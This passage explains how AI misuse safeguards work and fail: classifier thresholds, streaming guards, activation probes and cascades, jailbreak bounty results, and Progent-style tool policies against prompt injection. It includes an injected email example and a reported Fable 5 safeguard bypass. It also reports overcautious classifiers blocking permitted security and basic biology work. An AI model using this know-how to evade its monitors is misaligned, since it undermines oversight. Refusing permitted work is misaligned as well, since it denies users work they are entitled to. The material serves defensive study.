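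Errors can also come from the software around the classifier. During the prototype test, a fault in the system let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. This made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak.

A classifier trained on complete answers doesn't learn where the harm begins. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to find the starting point automatically. The team cut off a harmful answer after each token and had several language models finish it. If at least 85% of the completed answers were harmful or borderline, the cut-off text was suspect. Another model also judged the cut-off text alone, because a language model can turn an innocent opening into something harmful. The team marked the harm as starting at the first token that both tests flagged.

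The streaming version of Qwen3Guard learned from these labels. It flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look harmful or borderline, so that a single odd token doesn't end a conversation. The Qwen Team asked people to mark the sentence where each of 813 answers became harmful, and the first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. Harm was harder to detect in the long, untidy notes that reasoning models write before they answer. With the notes included, the guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The streaming version's F1 scores were roughly two points lower than those of the version that reads whole answers.

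*SentGuard* (2026) proposes a middle course of one check per sentence. The guard checks each sentence while the main model writes the next one, and the user sees a sentence only after it has passed. Text therefore appears slightly after the model generates it, but the guard evaluates complete sentences and runs far less often than once per token.

### Choosing a threshold when harm is rare

In the earlier support assistant example, 20 of 10,000 messages were harmful. Requests for help with a chemical weapon are probably much rarer. Suppose a large service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

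- Correct blocks: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Wrong blocks: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- Share of blocks that are correct: 95 / 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of blocked requests are harmless, compared with about 90% for the support assistant. The table shows the effect of moving this classifier's threshold, assuming the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width. The threshold rises with each row.

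| False-block rate | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 85 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 68 | 100 | 40% |

Real scores rarely follow bell curves this closely, so the pattern applies to real classifiers but the exact numbers don't. Moving from the second row to the last avoids blocking about 9,900 harmless users but lets 27 more harmful requests through. For insults, most companies would gladly accept that trade. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, a company might prefer to block the 9,900 harmless users. It could also keep the low threshold and send flagged requests to a better classifier instead of blocking them.

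Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false blocks. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those limits. One limit allowed false blocks to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a collection of real multi-turn conversations. HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each type of harm, so a developer can be strict about nerve agents and more relaxed about legal advice.

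Very low false-block rates are also hard to measure. A developer who finds no false blocks in 5,000 harmless conversations can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.06%. A rate of 0.06% would still mean 6,000 false blocks in 10 million requests.

A score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the items with that score are harmful. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw output, z, by a constant before applying the sigmoid function. The developer chooses the constant that makes the scores best match the labels on a separate set of examples.

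Even a calibrated score depends on how common harm was in those examples. If half of them were harmful, a score of 0.99 means the odds are 99 to 1 that the message is harmful. In the service with 100 harmful requests in 10 million, there are about 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so the same score means odds of only about 1 to 1,000. A threshold that works well on a balanced test can therefore wrongly block many harmless requests in real use.

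### How classifiers err outside their test sets

A classifier can also score poorly on a benchmark because the benchmark follows a different policy from the one it learned. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies differ. Developers can treat these cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the Aegis benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the same model did better in loose mode, scoring 81.3% compared with 68.8% in strict mode. A company that picks a classifier by its average score may therefore get the one whose policy best matches the benchmarks.

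Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found a similar problem with classifiers that look for prompt injection. They compared simple word-based detectors with larger neural networks, on data like the training set and on data from elsewhere. The neural networks did best overall, but the word-based detector was competitive on a test with harmless messages that resemble attacks, and no detector did best on every test. The results also depended heavily on the threshold. A detector can score most attacks above most harmless messages and still miss many attacks when the threshold is set high enough to block very few harmless messages.

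Harmless messages that resemble attacks are common. Some detectors react to words such as "ignore", which appear in many injected instructions, so a customer who writes "please ignore my last email, the kettle has arrived" could trigger a false alarm.

Changing the language can have an even larger effect. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translated harmful messages but not on translated harmless ones. As a result, it treated any non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Astroware then added translated harmless messages, but this helped only partly. In its multilingual evaluation, the released 0.8-billion-parameter model still blocked 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The larger, 4-billion-parameter model blocked 60.7% and 52.6%, respectively. The results table also lists a false-block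 rate of 22.1% for the smaller model in English, about five times its rate on the seven English benchmarks.

Astroware attributes the gap between languages to a shortage of training data, since models often refused to translate the harmful examples. A company that relied on the published English figures would turn away most of its harmless customers who write in Hindi or Tamil.

Tests of this kind can find errors but can't prove that there are none. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for such a proof. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each one turns a message into a list of numbers x₁ to x_d, its internal representation, and then calculates a score from a weighted sum:

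score = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b)

Kezins and colleagues recorded the internal representations of 10,000 toxic messages and drew a box around them, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each number. The lowest value of z anywhere in the box is easy to calculate, because each number can be set separately to whichever limit lowers the sum more:

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the classifier is guaranteed to flag everything in the box. None of the three classifiers passed this test, whether the researchers used one large box or several small ones.

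This is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1 and no constant b. Across the toxic messages, the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4. The worst corner of the box combines 1 with 4, which gives z = −2 and a score of 0.12, well below a threshold of 0.5. But perhaps no toxic message combines those values. Kezins and colleagues could not turn their failing points back into text, so they did not show that any real message gets through.

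They also used a looser test that estimates how likely representations of toxic text are to score above the threshold. At each classifier's best-balanced threshold, the estimate was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% with a much lower threshold, which would also block more harmless text. The study covers only toxicity and only classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so it is weak evidence about commercial guards. It does show that a classifier can score well on tests even when researchers can't prove anything about how it handles untested inputs.

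Attackers may also want a guard to block too much. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless pictures in ways that people would not notice. Four guards that check images together with text then wrongly flagged them in 78% to 84% of cases. The researchers had full access to the guards' parameters, which is realistic for guards that anyone can download but not for those kept private. An attacker could use such pictures to make a service reject its own customers, and the company might respond by switching the guard off.

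### Wrong blocks and verified access

Classifiers most often wrongly block people whose work involves dangerous subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers increased false blocks more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. A chemist may therefore be wrongly blocked every week even if most users never are.

Computer security has the same problem on a larger scale, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Antipov's Russian news report *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (July 2026) described how the filters of ChatGPT and Claude were hindering vulnerability researchers, even when they had the product owner's permission.

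Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, recounts a case from November in which a software developer asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to look for simple security holes in his own project. Claude Code found one that he could fix with a single line, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows people to test systems they own or operate, so the safeguards blocked permitted work. This is one person's account, but his blog post received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News.

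Anthropic deliberately accepts that its classifiers block some legitimate work. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and the company is trying to reduce false blocks for people who write secure code. Its main remedy is to let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic vets the applicants and then applies classifiers that block less.

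Verification provides information about the user that a better classifier could not get from the message alone. A site's owner and a thief may send exactly the same request to find the weak point in a login page, and no threshold can separate identical messages. Harmful requests should also be rarer among verified users, so the company can use a higher threshold for them without letting much more harm through. This depends on the quality of the vetting and on verified users keeping their accounts secure.

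Verified access works less well for people with a small, occasional need. Claude Code referred the developer in Cornelißen's account to the program for exceptions, but he used another model instead of applying. An attacker can also switch models, so the block protects the public only to the extent that the restricted model is better at the task than the models anyone can download.

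## Cheaper and stronger classifiers: whole exchanges, two stages and probes

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only a better classifier can reduce both, and better classifiers tend to need more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems that Anthropic built to succeed the design of Sharma and colleagues, which checked inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. The last system needs 3.5% as much computation as the old design, and red-teamers found fewer ways past it. Like the earlier prototype, it screens for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

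### Reading both sides of the conversation

A classifier that sees only one side of a conversation can miss meaning that depends on both sides. For example, it can't judge the reply "Yes, that's perfectly safe" without knowing the question. An exchange classifier therefore reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

The exchange classifier starts by scoring the user's message alone, as an input classifier does. Once the main model begins to answer, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it. The system saves its computations on the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

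Cunningham and colleagues had their usual input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, read the answers too. It needed no special training for this. The old output classifier was a smaller model, so the total computation used for checking rose by 50%.

To compare the designs, the researchers paid red-teamers to look for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The top bounty ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns. An automatic grader gave each answer points for the key information it contained. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer, and a jailbreak that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

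The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old design in about 695,000 attempts and 2 in the exchange classifier in about 226,000, which is less than half as many per attempt. Four jailbreaks against the old design worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

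These counts are small. If the two designs were equally strong, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The designs also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little, because the earlier research found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

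Almost all exchanges are harmless, and most are obviously so. A cascade saves money by having a small screening classifier read every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate main classifier, which decides whether to block them.

The screening classifier can raise many false alarms, because a harmless exchange that it flags is checked again rather than blocked. But it must miss few attacks, because the main classifier doesn't check what it lets through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal red-teaming. At that threshold, it sent about 10% of ordinary traffic to the main classifier.

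The screening classifier costs about a third as much to run as the main one. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is:

- Screening every exchange: 1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.333
- Checking one exchange in ten again: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- Total: 0.433
- Screening as a share of the total: 0.333 / 0.433 ≈ 77%

The cascade costs 43% as much as running the main classifier on everything. Even a free main classifier would cut the cascade's cost by only 23%, so any large further saving has to come from cheaper screening.

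In red-teaming, the cascade did about as well as the single exchange classifier, with 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. It used less than a fifth as much compute, but much of the reduction came from a newer main classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and from more efficient software.

OpenAI also uses a two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage screens for a topic, such as biology, rather than for signs of a jailbreak. A topic screen would send a student's question about cell division to the second stage, which uses more compute, while a jailbreak screen could let the question through.

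### Scoring the model's own activations

The main model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses these to choose the next token and normally discards them afterwards. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input.

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues used is linear, so it calculates its score from a weighted sum, like the toxicity classifiers that Kezins and colleagues studied:

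z_t = W · ψ_t + b

score = σ(z_t)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. A probe gets its list of numbers from the model it guards, while the toxicity classifiers have to run a separate language model to get theirs.

A probe therefore adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, which they say has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier based on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

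A score based on one token's activations jumps around, so Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on an average over the latest M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

They set the window length M to 16 tokens, which worked better than much shorter or longer windows. Averaging over the window limits the effect of a single odd token, while a harmful passage raises the average for as long as it lasts. In deployment, they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

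### Training for harm that appears late

Like the earlier output classifier, the probe has to score every token but is trained on labels for whole texts. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 100 tokens of ordinary chemistry. One turns harmful for its last 20 tokens and is labelled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labelled 0. Because the openings are identical, counting every token equally in training would push their score towards 0.5, even though they are harmless.

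Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ), summed over all tokens s

loss = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), summed over all tokens t

BCE is the same penalty for confident wrong verdicts that Sharma and colleagues used. The constant τ, which was 1 in these experiments, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. When τ is close to zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when it is very large, all tokens count equally.

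Suppose the probe handles the harmful exchange perfectly, with z̄ = −4 (a score of about 2%) throughout the opening and z̄ = +4 (about 98%) throughout the ending. With equal weights, the average loss would be about 3.35, almost all of it from the opening, so training would heavily penalise correct behaviour. With the new weights, each token in the ending counts about 3,000 times as much as one in the opening, and the loss falls to 0.025.

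The same weights also penalize false alarms heavily. In a harmless exchange of 120 tokens where z̄ is +4 at one token and −4 at the rest, the loss is about 0.05 with equal weights and 3.9 with the new ones. A large penalty makes sense because one flag is enough to stop an answer.

More attacks succeeded when Cunningham and colleagues removed either the averaging or the weighting, and most succeeded when they removed both. The weighted loss worked better than the first Constitutional Classifiers' method of training on the highest score so far.

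### Do the probe and the classifier make different mistakes?

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to get weapons information, none of whom had contributed to the training data. When the probe read every layer of the model, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, which was better than the screening classifier's result and almost as good as the main classifier's. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than either classifier did.

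Averaging the z values of the probe and the main classifier worked much better than using either alone. Averaging the screening and main classifiers gave a much smaller gain.

The probe seems to make different mistakes from the screening classifier and the main classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the jailbreak attempts by each classifier's score, then measured how closely the rankings agreed. The probe's ranking agreed less with the main classifier's than the screening classifier's did. Anthropic also argues that an attacker can trick a model into a bad answer more easily than control its internal activations.

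But their errors are not fully independent. The probe and the classifiers learned from largely the same generated exchanges, so all of them could miss a topic that is absent from that data. The attacks were also recorded beforehand. Someone attacking the combined system would look for prompts that get past both the probe and the classifier, so their errors might overlap more.

### The combined system

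The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two results:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose a pharmacist asks about overdoses of a toxic drug, and the probe gives z = 2 while the classifier gives z = −3. The combined value is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which corresponds to a score of 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer would continue, but the probe alone would have scored it 0.88 and blocked it.

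Anthropic ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which records a system's verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of 10 million queries, the system would escalate about 550,000 and flag 5,000, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges would go through. Some of the flagged queries were presumably real requests for help with weapons, so the false-block rate was probably a little below 0.05%.

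| System | Computing cost, compared with the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

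The drop in cost from 27.8% to 3.5% is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. If the cascade's 27.8% is 43% of the cost of running the main classifier on all traffic, that full cost would be about 64% on the table's scale. Running the main classifier on only 5.5% of traffic would then cost about 3.5%, so the probe would add almost nothing.

The final system blocked 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the updated version of the old design in the table. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. Both intermediate systems blocked less traffic than the final one.

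### How much the red-teaming shows

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. That is about two attempts a minute, so they probably automated much of the work. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

The lower vulnerability rate is encouraging but uncertain. If the final system were no stronger than the old design, a result this good would still happen by chance about one time in seven. Between campaigns, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, and raised the rewards for jailbreaks that worked on every question. The practice material should have helped the attackers, which makes the low count more impressive, but it may have been easier or harder to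 get the system to answer the new questions.

A bounty programme can also miss universal jailbreaks. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the cascade without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final system has faced only about a third as many attempts in the programme, so similar experts might well find a universal jailbreak for it too.

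Anthropic both designed and tested these systems. The tests cover only weapons that could cause mass casualties, not harder subjects such as computer security.

### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of caution

In June 2026, Anthropic used the same design to guard Claude Fable 5 against use in cyberattacks. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic and a trained classifier that helps decide what to block. Anthropic trained the classifier mainly on long agentic tasks. When the system flags a request, most products switch to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer.

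Anthropic tested the safeguards on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but the task was openly an attack, so the result is weak evidence of how well they handle disguised requests. The flag also came after 27 turns on average, by which time the model could have made some progress.

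Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reported a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the technique didn't give access to any ability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic retrained the classifier anyway, and the new version blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

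Many false blocks on Fable 5 were deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get further before it reaches anything dangerous. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At first, it blocked almost all biology requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model.

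Anthropic later reduced these blocks by rewriting the classifier's policy (its constitution) to describe harmless uses in detail, then retraining the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Switches to the weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. Most of the blocks had therefore come from a broad definition of what to block, which a design that used less compute or was more accurate would not have fixed. Another company that copies the two-stage design shouldn't expect a block rate of 0.05% unless its policy is similarly narrow.

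Red-teaming results also depend on definitions. Anthropic has proposed a five-level scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, from informational to critical. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, if it works for many kinds of attack, if it takes little effort to use and if it is easy to find. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. The new classifiers made fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5's had at launch, even though Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking.

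### Probes at other companies

Google has also deployed probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes that work on short texts often fail on long ones. Changing the probe's design helped with length, but reliable detection across different kinds of conversation also required more varied training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on 7,000 exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens each, so their test doesn't show how it handles longer ones, such as agent sessions, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

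*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI designed for such sessions and attached to its Beam model. The probe keeps a running memory of the session, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. For training, Alfano and colleagues divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk separately. Within each chunk, they applied a version of the weighted loss from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The probe can therefore learn that a request is harmful and the refusal that follows it is harmless.

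The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text with the policy in its prompt, caught 72.7%. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labels from the same procedure that produced the test labels, while Kimi K3 had one call per chunk and no special training. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other general-purpose models separated harmful from harmless better than the probe at low false-block rates.

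A false-block rate of 5% would be far too high for most services, but the harmless sessions in that test were unusually difficult. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the same setting.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on Beam from an automated red-teaming program. With the probe, the estimated share of attacks that succeeded unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, compared with 77 without the probe. The program had no feedback from the probe when it devised these attacks, so an attacker who could see when the probe flagged an attack might do better.

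Their measurements also show how much a probe slows the system down. The probe needs very little computation, but each token has to wait for its score before the user can see it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the main model's processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four.

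Anthropic has found another way to reuse the main model's work. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation immediately after it replies. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the check adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The check comes too late to stop the reply, but it can alert human reviewers to a pattern of misuse. Since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

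When a policy changes, Anthropic can reword the instructions for self-assessment but has to train a new probe. Alfano and colleagues hope to build probes that read a policy from a prompt. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe also depends on the version of the model it was trained on. An update can change what the activations represent, so the developer has to test the probe again and may have to retrain it.

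Training a probe also requires access to the model's activations. The kitchen company could get these from an open-weight model running on its own computers. If it rents a model through an online service that returns only text, it has to rely on the supplier's probes, which check for weapons and cyberattacks, not mistaken refunds.

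## Tool restrictions enforced by code

A company that rents a model can't read its activations, but it can check every refund, because refunds run on the company's own software. To issue one, the support assistant has to write a tool call such as this:

`issue_refund(order_id = 4417, amount = 62)`

A tool call has a name and typed arguments, such as an order number and a sum in dollars. A short program can compare the sum with a limit and get the same result every time, but it can't decide whether "we'll sort out your money" is a promise. The call also has no effect until the harness runs it, so the program can check it first.

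Consistency matters most when someone is trying to get past the check. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Engineers can't prove that a model will always enforce a rule, but they can sometimes prove that a small program will. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies three old requirements from computer security to agents: the check must run on every action, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify.

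### The basic restrictions

Most tool restrictions enforce least privilege by withholding permissions that the task doesn't require, whereas a prompt can only instruct an agent to follow that principle. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of an agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, but it needs no other access to the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. An agent's permissions should therefore change with each request, whereas a phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose.

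Developers have several ways to limit permissions:

- An allowlist names the tools that an agent may call and blocks all others. The support assistant has no reason to delete customer accounts, so that tool stays off its list.
- An argument check limits the values in a call, such as the size of a refund.
- A scoped credential is a password or access token that opens only part of a system. If the assistant's token can read orders but not payroll, a call for payroll data fails even when every other check has missed it.
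- A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses.
- Required confirmation holds a call until a person approves it.

Confirmation loses its value when people are asked for it constantly. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, and pay less attention as the requests pile up. The other restrictions should therefore allow or block most calls automatically, so that people review only the few that need thought.

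### Progent: a list of rules and a fixed procedure

Progent is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and combines an allowlist with argument checks. The details and results here come from the substantially revised May 2026 version of *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025).

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions. Suppose Maria Santos has signed in to the kitchen company's website and has two orders, 4417 and 4502. In simplified form, the policy for her conversation could be:

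```
allow get_order     when order_id in [4417, 4502]
allow issue_refund  when order_id in [4417, 4502] and amount <= 200
allow send_email    when to == "maria@example.com"
```

Progent checks each call in three steps:

1. It collects the rules for the tool in question and puts any "forbid" rules first.
2. It inserts the call's arguments into each rule's conditions. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the matter.
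3. If no rule's conditions hold, it blocks the call.

The refund of $62 on order 4417 passes because the order is on the list and the sum is below $200. A call to `issue_refund(order_id = 9120, amount = 62)` fails because order 9120 belongs to someone else, so no rule allows the refund. Progent denies any call that no rule allows, including calls to tools the policy's writers didn't anticipate. After a block, it normally sends the agent an error message with the reason, so the agent can try something else. A rule can also make Progent end the session or ask the user.

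No language model takes part in this check, but the policy still has gaps. Its conditions cover only the arguments of a single call, so two refunds of $150 on the same order would both pass. The rule also can't enforce the thirty-day limit, because the order's age isn't one of the arguments. The company has to check the refund total and the order's age in its refund software. It should also have code fill in the order numbers from Maria's login. If the assistant supplied them, a customer might persuade it to add one that isn't theirs.

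### Where a model's judgment comes back in

The support assistant does the same few jobs, so the company's staff can write its rules by hand. That isn't possible for a general assistant that might receive any request, so Progent has a language model write a policy for each request and revise it as the agent works.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy, P₁, allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted on Slack (a workplace chat service), so the model proposes P₂, which adds tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, P₃ allows posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent has no permission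 to send email, so the attack works only if the policy changes again.

Progent sorts these changes by a mathematical test. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows:

- The change from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P).
- Otherwise, it is an expansion.

An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks for any call that the proposed policy P′ allows and the current policy P does not. The change takes effect automatically if there is no such call and needs approval otherwise. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an injection has fooled the model that writes the policy.

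The solver can prove that permissions have expanded, but not that the expansion is justified. It classifies both the useful Slack tools and the malicious email tool as expansions, so the approver has to tell them apart. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would rarely have to decide.

The first policy and every update therefore depend on a model's judgment. The first policy is safer, because the model writes it from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. For updates, a model first decides, without seeing what the tool returned, whether the policy might need to change. The model reads the result and drafts a new policy only if it decides that a change might be needed.

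### How well Progent holds up

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with prompt injections planted in the material the agent reads. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as without Progent.

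In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The approval step therefore contributed nothing to the low attack success rates, which were largely due to the policies that GPT-4o wrote. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and careful human review of the first policy and every expansion reduced it to zero. Most of the failures on ASB involved a malicious tool with a name and description very similar to those of a legitimate one.

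The benchmark attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can revise an attack that fails. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one such attack.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests defences with a program that keeps rewriting its injections according to which ones succeed. The program succeeded 52.4% of the time against a GPT-4o-mini agent with no defence, 28.0% against PIGuard, a classifier that had stopped all the fixed attacks, and 7.7% against Progent. Rewording an injection can get it past a classifier, but the resulting tool call still has to satisfy Progent's rules.

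Rules this tight can also stop the agent from doing its job. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which an agent finds out what it needs to do only as it goes along, for example when a shop's website tells it to log in before paying. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of them with no defence and 6.7% with Progent. With about 33 tools to choose from per task, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, the policy writer often withheld one that the agent needed later, and these mistakes accumulated over long tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about half of the tasks without Progent and 25.0% with it. *AgentDyn* cites the 2025 version of Progent, so the current one may do better. The support assistant, with its three tools and predictable requests, is much closer to the conditions in which Progent worked well.

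### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Progent limits what an agent can do after an injection has misled it. Some other designs are meant to prevent untrusted text from influencing the agent's decisions at all.

Databases once had a similar problem. Websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a database command, so a visitor could type a command instead of a name. Programmers fixed this with parameterized queries, which set the structure of the command first and then insert the visitor's text purely as data. This fix doesn't work inside a language model, because nothing in ordinary language separates instructions from data. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the separation has to happen outside the model.

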